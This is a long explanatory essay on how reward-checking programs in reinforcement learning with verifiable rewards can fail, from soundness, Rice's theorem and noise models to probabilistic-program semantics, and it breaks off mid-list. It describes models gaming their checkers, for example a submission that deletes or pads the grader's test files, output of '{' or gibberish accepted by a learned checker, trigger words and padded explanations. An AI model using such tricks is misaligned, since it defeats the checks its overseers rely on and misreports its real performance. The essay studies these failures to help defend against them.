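# Verifying that the program computing a reward means what its designers assume

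## A reward is the output of a program run on untrusted input

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by having a computer program score what they write. It suits tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, a function with unit tests (short programs that run the function on chosen inputs and check the results), or a theorem with a formal proof. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. *Tulu 3* kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method in which a second neural network learns to predict human ratings, but replaced that network with a verification function.

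Training repeats one short loop. The model receives a task and samples several answers, the program scores each of them (usually 1 or 0), and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers likelier and low-scoring ones rarer. A common update rule, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and gives answer i in a group of G answers to the same task the advantage

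A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

so that an answer counts as good or bad only relative to its siblings. This spares the trainer the value function, a further network that estimates how well the model should be doing, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names as the main difference from GRPO's predecessor, PPO. If two answers out of eight score 1, those two get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6, whether or not the two are correct. Nothing in the formula refers to correctness. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward programs, accordingly note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

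Many practitioners regard the checker as the safe part of the training setup. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of RLVR, with one exception for answers that pass verification without being correct. That exception is broad. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, points out that the reward is executable software that parses text, extracts an answer, compares values, runs tests and enforces time limits, and a programmer can get any of those steps wrong. Its input comes from a model that training pushes towards whatever raises the reward. Reward programmers are therefore in much the same position as web server programmers, who have long assumed that some of their input comes from people looking for bugs.

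### The vocabulary

The *evaluator* is the program that returns the reward, and the *submission* is the model output that it scores. When the submission is itself a program or a proof, the evaluator acts as an interpreter, running or checking what it receives. The *denotation* of a submission p, written ⟦p⟧, is the mathematical object it stands for. For example, the texts "1/2" and "0.5" denote the same number. Similarly, a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n denotes the same function as a line that returns n(n+1)/2. For a programming language, theorists define the denotation of an expression from the denotations of its parts, so that ⟦x + y⟧ is the sum of ⟦x⟧ and ⟦y⟧.

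An evaluator is *sound* if it never gives high reward to a submission that lacks the property the reward is meant to certify. It is *complete* if it never refuses reward to a submission that has the property. Either property is of little use alone, since an evaluator that always returns 0 is sound and one that always returns 1 is complete. Real evaluators are neither perfectly sound nor perfectly complete. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) took 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems, rewrote them in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, and ran four widely used checkers on the results, so every rejection was an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, and a full stop after the right answer could be enough to cause a rejection.

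Those are failures of completeness. Xin also found a failure of soundness in a checker that accepts any number within one part in ten thousand of the reference. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, so a model that answers 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000 earns full reward.

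The *trusted base* is everything that has to be right for a soundness claim to hold. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. When the claim rests on a proof, the survey lists the base as including formal models of components such as the processor, components that have no formal model, such as the operating system, and the tools that check the proof. Even a simple answer checker's trusted base includes the answer key, the parsing library and the version of that library's runtime, which Xin had to pin because behaviour differs between versions.

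CompCert, a C compiler, is the best-studied case of a strong theorem that relies on a trusted base, meaning parts assumed correct without proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) states that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program does nothing that C leaves undefined, then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. A proof assistant has checked the proof. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, nevertheless made CompCert silently produce wrong code. Six of the bugs they found were in the front end, which the proof did not then cover. Others came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers then extended the proof to more of the front end, and about six processor-years of testing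 found no wrong code in the development version of early 2011. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) reports that the platform's core strictly avoids CompCert extensions that nobody has proved correct.

### Right on a test set, right for every input

The same compiler study shows how much fixed test suites can miss. Compiler developers rely mainly on such suites, but Yang and colleagues wrote a generator of random valid C programs and over three years reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another. The suites had missed these bugs because their writers had not thought of such programs.

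Regehr, who co-wrote the study, later ran a million random programs through a newer version of CompCert and through the two main open-source compilers, GCC and Clang, and found no bug in any of the three. The compilers look alike on that test, but only CompCert has a theorem that also covers programs that were not tested.

The difference matters for a reward, though it may hardly matter to an ordinary compiler user, since most people write ordinary programs. Suppose a designer tests an evaluator on submissions drawn from some distribution D and finds that it wrongly accepts one in a million. Training replaces D with the distribution of whatever the model now writes, and shifts that distribution towards accepted submissions, including the wrongly accepted ones. The measured rate is an average over D, so it does not limit how often the error occurs after the shift. If no submission triggers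 a wrongful acceptance, the error rate is zero under every distribution, and the designer need not predict what the model will learn to write.

A search can find an evaluator's errors from repeated rewards alone, without access to its source code. Ray planted realistic bugs in small evaluators and let a search draw from a fixed pool of answer templates. The search found a rewarded wrong answer within two queries in 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic and 98 of 100 on structured commands to software tools, and it always found one within four. Because the pool was small and the bugs were deliberate, we can infer little from this speed about real training runs. Stricter versions of the same evaluators yielded no exploits, but Ray cautions that this result covers only the generated cases, not all possible submissions.

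A wrongful acceptance does no harm if the model never produces the input that triggers it, and Gupta and Joshi call an error "exploitable" only if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. A designer may therefore not need soundness on every input. But relying on this requires knowing in advance which errors the optimiser will find, and that is usually harder to establish than a property of the evaluator.

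### Reward that depends only on meaning

A useful condition to ask of an evaluator is that the reward should depend on a submission only through its meaning:

R(p) = r(p).

Here R is the reward as a function of the submitted text, and r is a function of what the text denotes. The evaluator must therefore give p and q the same reward whenever they have the same denotation. Xin's audit tests this condition directly, and the trailing full stop violates it. Accepting 10,001 does not violate it, because the tolerance test depends only on the number, but in that case r itself is the wrong function. The condition constrains the form of the reward, so an evaluator can meet it and still reward the wrong thing.

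To see it fail in a way that a model could profit from, take a toy grader. The task is to write a function that returns the absolute value of a whole number. A folder holds four tests, with inputs 3, 0, −2 and −7. The grader loads the submission, collects the tests it finds in the folder, runs them, and returns

R = tests passed / tests collected.

A submission that returns its input unchanged passes the tests on 3 and 0 and receives 2/4 = 0.5. If it also contains a line that deletes the two tests with negative inputs on loading, the grader collects only two tests, both pass, and the reward is 1, although the function has not changed. If the line instead adds 96 tests that always pass, the reward is 98/100. These three submissions have the same denotation but receive different rewards, so no function r can satisfy the condition. Dividing by four regardless of what the folder holds defeats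 the deletion, but it raises the padded submission's reward to 98/4 unless the grader also counts passes on its own four tests only.

The designer has to fix p as the object the task asked for, here a function from whole numbers to whole numbers, before considering how the evaluator runs. If deleting a file counted as part of what the program does, the denotations would differ, but the condition would then hold for nearly any evaluator and would be useless as a guarantee.

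Choosing what an answer denotes can be delicate even when nobody tampers with anything. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the label of each train: train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound. The evaluator compared labels only on the given trains, where the rule and the list agree. If an answer denotes its labels for those trains, the two answers mean the same thing and *should* earn the same reward. If it denotes a function that labels any collection of trains, they differ. Helff and colleagues added a second check based on this wider reading, which retests the answer after renaming the trains but keeping their colours. Only the rule passes. When they trained a model using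 this check, the incentive to list labels disappeared.

### Rice's theorem and the ways round it

No evaluator program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it does what the task requires. This follows from Rice's theorem (1951), which concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can take an arbitrary program as input, always stop, and always answer correctly whether that input has the property.

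Suppose a checker could recognise exactly the programs that square a number. Take any program a and input i, and write a new program t that first runs a on i, discards the result, and then returns the square of its own input. If a halts on i, t is a squaring program; if a runs forever, t never returns anything. Running the checker on t would therefore settle whether a halts on i. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for all a and i, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument works for functions other than squaring.

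Rice's theorem severely limits when the condition above can hold. If an evaluator always returns a reward, accepts programs in a general-purpose language, and depends only on the function each one computes, it must give them all the same reward. Otherwise it would decide a non-trivial property of those functions, which the theorem rules out. Even the honest version of the toy grader needs a time limit, because a submission may loop forever, and under that limit a slow correct program earns less than a fast one that computes the same function. Designers can get around this in three ways, each with a drawback.

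Designers can restrict the language in which untrusted programs are written. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that describe statistical models, where a trusted scorer computes the reward by running an untrusted program. The rules concern how a program is written, so a checker can decide whether a program obeys them. The paper proves that no program obeying the rules can commit likelihood hacking, which means reporting a likelihood that belongs to no genuine model. However, the rules also exclude some harmless programs.

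They can test finitely many inputs, as unit tests do. This works for any language, and gives up the claim about every other input.

Designers can instead require a proof with each submission. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* proposed this for computers that must run untrusted code. The producer supplies a proof that the code obeys a published safety policy, and the host checks it mechanically and quickly, without having to trust the producer. Finding a proof can be very hard, but the producer does that work, and in RLVR the producer is the model. Rewards from a proof assistant such as Lean work the same way, so a correct submission without a proof receives no reward.

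### Where meaning can slip

Even when a designer has taken one of these routes and has a theorem, the reward that reaches the training loop can mean something other than what the designer thinks. The error can be in the evaluator's rules, the running code, or the stated target.

The *evaluator's rules* are the method as specified on paper. They determine which answers count as equal, which programs the language admits, and which steps a proof may take. A tolerance of one part in ten thousand is a bad rule for whole numbers, even if the code implements it correctly. A soundness theorem applies to these rules.

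The *running code* is what executes. Karwowski and colleagues say that their type-checking cannot prevent failures such as numerical overflow, where a number grows too large for the machine to represent. They add that, because Python lets a program alter objects while it runs, a checker for models written in Python cannot be made complete. The toy grader's fault was also in the running code. Dividing passes by tests is a reasonable rule for a fixed set of tests, but the code let the submission edit the set.

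The *stated target* is the property the rules are about, and it may not be the one the designer wanted. A specification can omit a requirement, or an answer key can be wrong.

Experience with verified software suggests that, once somebody has proved the rules, the remaining errors tend to be in the other two places. Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several machines) whose developers had formally verified them, and found 16 bugs. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted their abstract on a system safety mailing list, and Faria (2017), replying under the same title, added a more important passage about where the bugs were. They were in the specifications, in the code connecting the verified part to the rest, and in auxiliary tools. In more than eight months of work, including a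 deliberate search for protocol bugs, Fonseca's team found none in the verified protocols. Three systems are a small sample, but CompCert's history shows the same pattern.

The stated target is the hardest of the three to check by machine. *SWE-Proof* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs. A verifier compares the agent's implementation with a formal specification, and three model judges then vote on whether that implementation and the submitted patch describe the same behaviour. The benchmark's documentation lists what each grader does not establish. When the specification was supplied to the agent, a favourable vote does not establish that either the implementation or the patch meets the issue's requirements. A stronger verifier would not change this, because the issue is written in ordinary English and the verifier works only from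 the specification.

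## What training does with an evaluator's mistakes

When an error in any of these three places affects the reward, the evaluator either rewards a wrong submission (a false positive) or gives no reward to a right one (a false negative). The damage depends less on how often this happens than on whether the model can learn to make it happen.

### Errors that ignore the submission

Take an evaluator whose mistakes are pure chance. Let r* be 1 for a correct submission and 0 for a wrong one, and let R be the reward actually paid. The evaluator pays for a wrong submission with probability a and refuses a correct one with probability b, whatever the submission contains. A correct submission then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so

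E[R | r*] = a + (1 − a − b) r*.

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, correct submissions earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.3. Correct submissions earn more as long as a + b is below 1. At 1 the reward carries no information, and above 1 training favours wrong answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant a and leaves the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index.

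Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. In their simplified model of GRPO every answer is either good or bad, and the share of bad answers, w, changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the step size and σ the standard deviation of the reward. The sign of J decides whether bad answers die out or take over, and its size affects only the speed. When they trained a small model to write Python under artificial noise, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as predicted.

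Real runs stop well short of the limit, so a delay can still lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that those Python runs at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. Many trainers also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training then settles on a mixture of good and bad answers that depends on J.

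The derivation assumes that a is the same for every wrong submission. If so, all wrong answers have the same expected reward, and the model has nothing to learn from the evaluator's mistakes. But an evaluator is usually a deterministic program, so if it wrongly accepts a submission once, it will accept that submission every time.

### An exploit that starts at one in a thousand

Now let one kind of wrong submission always pay, and suppose the model produces it in 1 sample out of 1,000. The other 999 are honest attempts, which succeed 20% of the time and which the evaluator scores correctly. A simple model of learning called multiplicative weights multiplies the probability of each kind of behaviour by e^(η × its average reward) at every update, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If x is the exploit's share of samples, the log-odds ln(x/(1 − x)) therefore rise at each update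 by

η(1 − 0.2) = 0.8η.

The exploit's log-odds start at ln(0.001/0.999), or about −6.9. The exploit becomes as likely as the honest attempts when its log-odds reach 0, after 6.9/(0.8η) ≈ 8.6/η updates.

With η = 0.1, this takes 86 updates. Over that time the average reward rises from 0.20 to 0.60, while the share of correct submissions halves from 20% to 10%. After another 86 updates, 99.9% of samples are exploits. Making the exploit rarer doesn't help much here, because starting from one in a million only doubles the number of updates in the first stage.

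This evaluator would have looked excellent if someone had measured it before training. It rewards about one wrong submission in 800 and never rejects a correct one, so J is 0.999. The noisy evaluator above, with J = 0.5, looks far worse but would still have taught the model to solve the task.

The example is harsher than real training in two respects. First, it holds honest success at 20%. If the model learns the task, honest success rises and the exploit's advantage shrinks. At 100% the exploit has no advantage, though nothing pushes it out either. Second, the example lets a rare behaviour grow as easily as a common one. A model learns about a behaviour only when it samples it, so Rad and colleagues' equation also multiplies the change in log-odds by p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's share. At a share of one in a thousand that factor is about 0.001, so the exploit would grow much more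 slowly at first.

In a neural network, however, behaviours share parameters, so an update on honest answers can also move the exploit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived an expression that includes this effect. They assume an evaluator that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If p is the share of answers accepted and q the share of those that are hacks, then under smooth, continuous training the log-odds of hacks against correct answers change at the rate

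p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

Here s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers respectively. The first term is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours hacks even more. It can also be negative, in which case learning the task inhibits hacking. The second term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with q, so hacking tends to reinforce itself once it is common.

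Search without training can also find an evaluator's worst mistakes. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, generated N short programs for each task and kept the one with the highest score. When the score came from running the program, the true quality of the chosen program rose steadily to 0.83 at N = 2,048. When it came from a simple learned scorer, true quality peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.10, although the score kept rising. In a richer programming language, the true quality of the learned scorer's choices levelled off instead of falling.

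### Rule-based and learned checkers for mathematics

Mathematics answers can be checked by hand-written rules or by language models. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of checker, first on fixed answers and then as rewards. They collected 8,000 model answers from four datasets and used GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators, to decide which were correct. When one of three popular rule-based checkers accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But these checkers recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset, because they missed equivalences such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". They missed a larger share of correct answers when stronger models wrote them, which is worrying because the training is meant to produce stronger models.

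A language model can recover some of these answers. Huang and colleagues had a small general-purpose model recheck the answers that the rules rejected, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined reward averaged 57.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with rules alone. They then fine-tuned the small model to check answers. On a fixed set of answers, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

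The checker performed worse when used as a reward. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply above the oracle reward, which GPT-4o computed on samples from the same training questions. The oracle reward later fell steeply and training collapsed. The model had learned to output a single symbol such as "{", or a long run of gibberish, which the checker accepted.

The checker had this weakness before anyone fine-tuned it. In a separate test, the original small model accepted an empty symbol in place of an answer 23.6% of the time, yet the training run that used it showed no hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a run without hacking shows only that this particular model didn't exploit the evaluator, and a stronger model still could. They also tested a checker that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning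 first. It resisted nearly all the attacks, and its training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's.

### Planting the mistake on purpose

When a checker's mistakes arise naturally, it is hard to tell which mistake caused which effect. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) therefore planted errors in an exact evaluator for adding and subtracting decimal numbers. Training with the original, exact evaluator raised their two models from about 20% correct to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but had little effect on final accuracy.

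Egashira and colleagues then rewarded any answer that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, and with "python" it collapsed to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training (figures from Gupta and Joshi's survey). The model put "Certainly" at the start of mostly sound working, but with "python" it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. The researchers measure this difference by a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage, computed from the true reward, of the answers that contain it. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse. Those with a positive value tended to produce a plateau, because once every answer in a group earns full reward, there are no differences in reward left to learn from.

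Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared, unlike in the exploit example. The true part of the reward presumably discouraged them faster than the planted part could reinforce them. So rarity can protect a training run, but only if the behaviour usually fails and the model samples it too rarely for training to reinforce it.

Another of their experiments shows why an evaluator's error rate is a poor guide to the quality of the trained model. One evaluator accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true sum, above or below. A second accepted near misses on one side only, so it made strictly fewer mistakes. But it produced the worse model, probably because the model learned a consistent bias towards guessing high or low.

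False negatives did less harm, even when they were extreme. When the evaluator rejected every answer written in English, nearly all correct answers received no reward at first. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other learned to repeat English words, which made the language detector misclassify its answers.

### Seven ways to degrade an exact evaluator

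*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses errors closer to those that designers make. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain the decisions of access-control policies, which are small programs that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model explains each decision by citing the features that settle it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features those are. The exact reward falls if the model leaves out a relevant feature or adds an irrelevant one.

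Arunkumar and colleagues degraded this evaluator in seven ways and trained against each version for 150 steps, while also scoring every output with the exact evaluator. Before training, they measured each version's *selection error*, which is how often it ranks the worse of two explanations higher when their true quality differs, counting a tie as half an error. The model's true reward at the start was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

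| Reward used in training | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Pays if the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Pays for relevant features, no deduction for irrelevant ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Pays for the right decision, ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
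| The same, 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The same, 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The rewards in the second and third rows have no penalty for padding, and the model learned to pad. In one late example, it cited eight features when three determined the decision. One of these evaluators gave a score of 0.940 on held-out requests when the true figure was 0.667. When the reward depended only on the decision, nearly every output received full reward immediately, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. An evaluator using an outdated policy with one rule missing did no measurable harm, because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. A language-model judge also did no harm in the single run that used one.

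In this experiment, randomly misreading each of ten features 15% of the time disturbed about 80% of outputs and did roughly as much harm as the padding. But per unit of selection error, evaluators that overrate did 2.3 times as much harm as those that underrate. When the team repeated the work with other software and a second model, the evaluator that rewards sufficient features did harm in all ten runs. The loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the team could not explain the difference. We can therefore trust the direction of the effect more than its size, and both come from small models on one narrow task.

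### The case for tolerating noise

There is respectable evidence that training can tolerate a lot of evaluator error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and, with probability f, inverted every test result for a group of answers. Inverting a group reverses the sign of all its advantages, so the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times its value without noise and keeps the correct sign for any f below a half. The final score stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free 89.0% at the tested noise rates up to 20%, and was about 2 points below it at 30%. The 95% confidence intervals at 20% noise extend almost 3 points below the noise-free score, so the losses could be somewhat larger.

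This result depends heavily on the kind of noise. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time the model saw a problem, regardless of what the model wrote, so there was nothing to exploit. They say the experiments do not cover persistent blind spots. Even at 10% noise, inverting individual answers instead of whole groups lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%. When they replaced the tests with language-model judges, a 30-billion-parameter judge worked nearly as well as the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked early at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2% while the judge's reward kept rising. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in medicine, where a model trained with a weak judge lost a quarter of its gains between steps 200 and 450, while one trained with a stronger judge continued to improve.

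Earlier studies had claimed that models learn well even from answer keys that are entirely wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked one of these keys and found that 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed those, a model trained on the rest scored 8 to 10 points lower on mathematics benchmarks than one trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. The wrong answers had come from the same model before training, so a key like this rewards the model every time it repeats a mistake it already tends to make.

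Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of this disagreement disappears once the studies are sorted by the kind of error they used. However, determinism alone does not make an error exploitable. In one study they cite, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward, but the share of solutions wrongly rewarded did not grow over 800 steps. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

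### Correcting the reward, and checking it from outside

If a and b are known, the noise equation can be inverted. The quantity

(R − a) / (1 − a − b)

has an average of exactly r*, at the price of a noisier reward as J approaches 0. In GRPO the correction has to come after the group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any shift or rescaling. A variant needs only b, which a trainer can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, this variant raised one score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the planted errors were false negatives tied to answer format, but gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. It failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even with the true error rates supplied.

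Nobody has tested these corrections against an exploit. In the example above, a correction based on the initial measurement would change almost nothing, because *a* is only 0.00125 at the start but reaches 0.56 by the time the exploit draws level.

The trainer also cannot reliably detect the evaluator's mistakes from the training record. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two worlds with the same evaluator, one in which every accepted answer is correct and another in which some are wrong. The training loop uses only the evaluator's verdicts, so the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients have the same distribution in both worlds. Any alarm computed from them must therefore go off equally often in both. The proof does not rule out a person reading the answers and noticing gibberish, since that person knows what a correct answer looks like.

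Some correctness information therefore has to come from outside the faulty evaluator. Moya and colleagues add audits, in which a trusted source labels a sample of accepted answers, and use the labels to steer each update away from hacks. In a language-model experiment, this reversed a decline in correctness. Egashira and colleagues rescued most stalled runs by switching to the exact evaluator on every tenth step, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

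Audits of random samples also tend to find an exploit late. In the worked example, when one submission in 1,000 uses the exploit, an auditor would have to check about 600 accepted answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. By the time half of submissions use it, five out of six accepted answers are exploits, and checking two is usually enough to find one.

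## What a probabilistic program means: soft conditioning and unnormalised measures

Checking whether a reward depends only on a submission's meaning requires an exact definition of that meaning. Theorists have given one for probabilistic programs, which describe statistical models. Such a program draws random values and weights each run by how well those values fit the observed data. The average weight over all possible runs is the marginal likelihood Z(y) of the data y. Statisticians also call it the model evidence, because it indicates how well the model fits the data. Karwowski and colleagues used its logarithm as the reward when they trained a language model to write such programs.

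### One coin, one flip

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. Somebody flips the coin once and records y = 1 for heads or y = 0 for tails. As a program, the model is

```
let p = sample(uniform(0, 1)) in
observe(y, bernoulli(p));
return(p)
```

The `sample` command draws a value for p. The `observe` command uses the recorded y instead of drawing a value. It multiplies the run's weight, which starts at 1, by the probability that such a coin would give y, which is p for heads and 1 − p for tails. The last line returns p as the run's result.

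Take four runs that happen to draw the following values:

| p drawn | Weight if y = 1 | Weight if y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Over all possible runs the average becomes an integral:

Z(1) = ∫₀¹ p dp = 1/2 and Z(0) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p) dp = 1/2.

The weights also show how one flip should change our beliefs about the coin. After a head, the two runs with p above one half have weights 0.6 and 0.9, which together make up 75% of the total of 2.0. The exact calculation divides each weight by Z(1), which gives the posterior distribution, with density 2p. Under this distribution, the probability that p is above one half is also 0.75, though four draws would not usually match the exact answer. Before the division, the weights form an *unnormalised measure*, which assigns a non-negative amount to every set of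 values of p but has a total of 1/2 instead of 1.

A third command, `score(t)`, multiplies the weight by exp(t), where t can be any number the program computes. Karwowski and colleagues use the exponential because software usually adds logarithms of weights. In much of the earlier literature, `score` multiplies the weight by its argument directly. Adding `score(2)` to the coin program multiplies the weight of every run by e², about 7.39. The posterior stays the same because the factor is the same for every run, but Z(1) rises from 0.5 to 3.69, which is too large to be a probability.

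### Discarding runs and reweighting them

A more intuitive way to take account of data is *hard conditioning*, in which each run also simulates the flip and we discard the run if the simulated flip differs from the recorded one. If the recorded flip is a head, we keep 30% of the runs with p = 0.3 on average, which has the same average effect as keeping them all with weight 0.3. *Soft conditioning* reweights runs instead of discarding them.

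Discarding runs can waste almost all of them. Staton, in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, asks how likely a candidate is to win after a poll of 100 people splits 51 to 49. The program draws the candidate's share of the vote uniformly, simulates 100 votes, and discards runs that don't match the poll. The candidate wins in about 58% of the remaining runs. Only about one run in 10³¹ survives if it has to reproduce all 100 votes in order, and one in 101 if only the totals have to match. The weighted version in Staton's *Programming language foundations for statistics* keeps every run, gives each the weight v⁵¹(1 − v)⁴⁹, where v is its vote share, and arrives at the same answer.

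Discarding runs that don't match the data fails when the data are continuous. *Probabilistic Programs as Measures* (Staton, 2020) gives the example of someone who has forgotten what day it is and sees a gap of 15 minutes between two buses. Buses come at random, averaging ten an hour on weekdays and three an hour at weekends. A simulated gap will almost never be exactly 0.25 hours, so almost every run would be discarded. Soft conditioning weights each run by the probability density of the observed gap, which is 3e^(−0.75) ≈ 1.42 for a weekend and 10e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.82 for a weekday. Multiplying these densities by the prior probabilities of 2/7 and 5/7 gives 0.405 and 0.586. Their sum is Z = 0.991, so the probability that it is the weekend is 0.405/0.991 ≈ 0.41.

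The value 1.42 is a density, and it is too large to be a probability. We can still weight runs by density because weighting is the limit of a procedure that accepts or rejects them. Suppose we accept a run when its simulated gap is within ε of 0.25 hours. For small ε, the probability of acceptance is about 2ε times the density. The factor 2ε is the same for every run, so it cancels when we divide by the total, and the posterior approaches the one from weighting as ε shrinks to zero. This argument requires the densities to be continuous near the data and every run to contain the factor 2ε the same number of times, and either condition can fail.

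Soft conditioning also suits evidence that is inherently vague. If a sensor reads c and the program computes a true value x, Borgström, Dal Lago and colleagues (2015), in *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming*, suggest multiplying the weight by exp(−(x − c)²), which is 1 when x equals c and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The program could instead continue with a probability equal to that factor and otherwise fail. Borgström and colleagues prove that both methods give the same distribution of results, but the second adds an irrelevant random draw and many failed runs.

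### Why a program may set its own weights

The designers of these languages let `score` accept any number because they wanted posteriors, and the usual algorithms for computing posteriors need weights only up to a constant factor. Accepting any number seems reckless, though, if the total weight will be used as a reward.

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm shows why. It moves from one run to another, proposing a small random change each time. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, it accepts a move from a run of weight w to a run of weight w′ with probability

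min(1, w′/w),

where the weights include the density of the random draws. After a head, a move from p = 0.6 to p = 0.3 therefore succeeds half the time. With `score(2)` in the program, both weights are 7.39 times larger and the ratio is still one half. Borgström and colleagues proved that an algorithm of this kind converges to the program's normalised distribution, and a program has the same normalised distribution as a copy with all its weights halved.

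Free weights have many legitimate uses. Karwowski and colleagues mention custom priors and expert knowledge, and Staton mentions weights based on how similar two images are, which need not be likelihoods. Free weights also allow importance sampling, which draws from a convenient distribution and corrects the weights. For example, to sample from a density f on the positive numbers, a program can draw x from the exponential distribution with density e^(−x) and multiply the weight by f(x)e^x.

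Removing the `score` keyword would not stop a program from multiplying its weight by a number it chooses, because `observe` can do the same. An exponential distribution with rate r has density r at zero, so a program that observes the constant 0 from it multiplies its weight by r. Staton uses this to define `score` in terms of `observe`. Conversely, `observe` is a `score` whose value comes from a density. The important difference is whether the observed value is part of the data or chosen by the program.

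### From runs to measures

Nobody can list all the runs of a program that draws real numbers, so a general definition has to build the measure from the program's text. A measure gives each measurable set of outcomes a size from 0 to infinity, and the size of the union of countably many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their sizes. The measurable sets include any set a modeller is likely to need. A *kernel* is a function that takes an input and returns a measure, where the size of each set varies with the input regularly enough to be integrated. This kind of kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.

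A program p denotes a kernel. Karwowski and colleagues divide its inputs into parameters ρ, such as the known conditions of an experiment, and data y. Each command has its own rule, where U is any set of results:

- ⟦return(v)⟧(U) is 1 if v lies in U and 0 otherwise.
- ⟦sample(d)⟧(U) is the probability that the distribution d gives to U.
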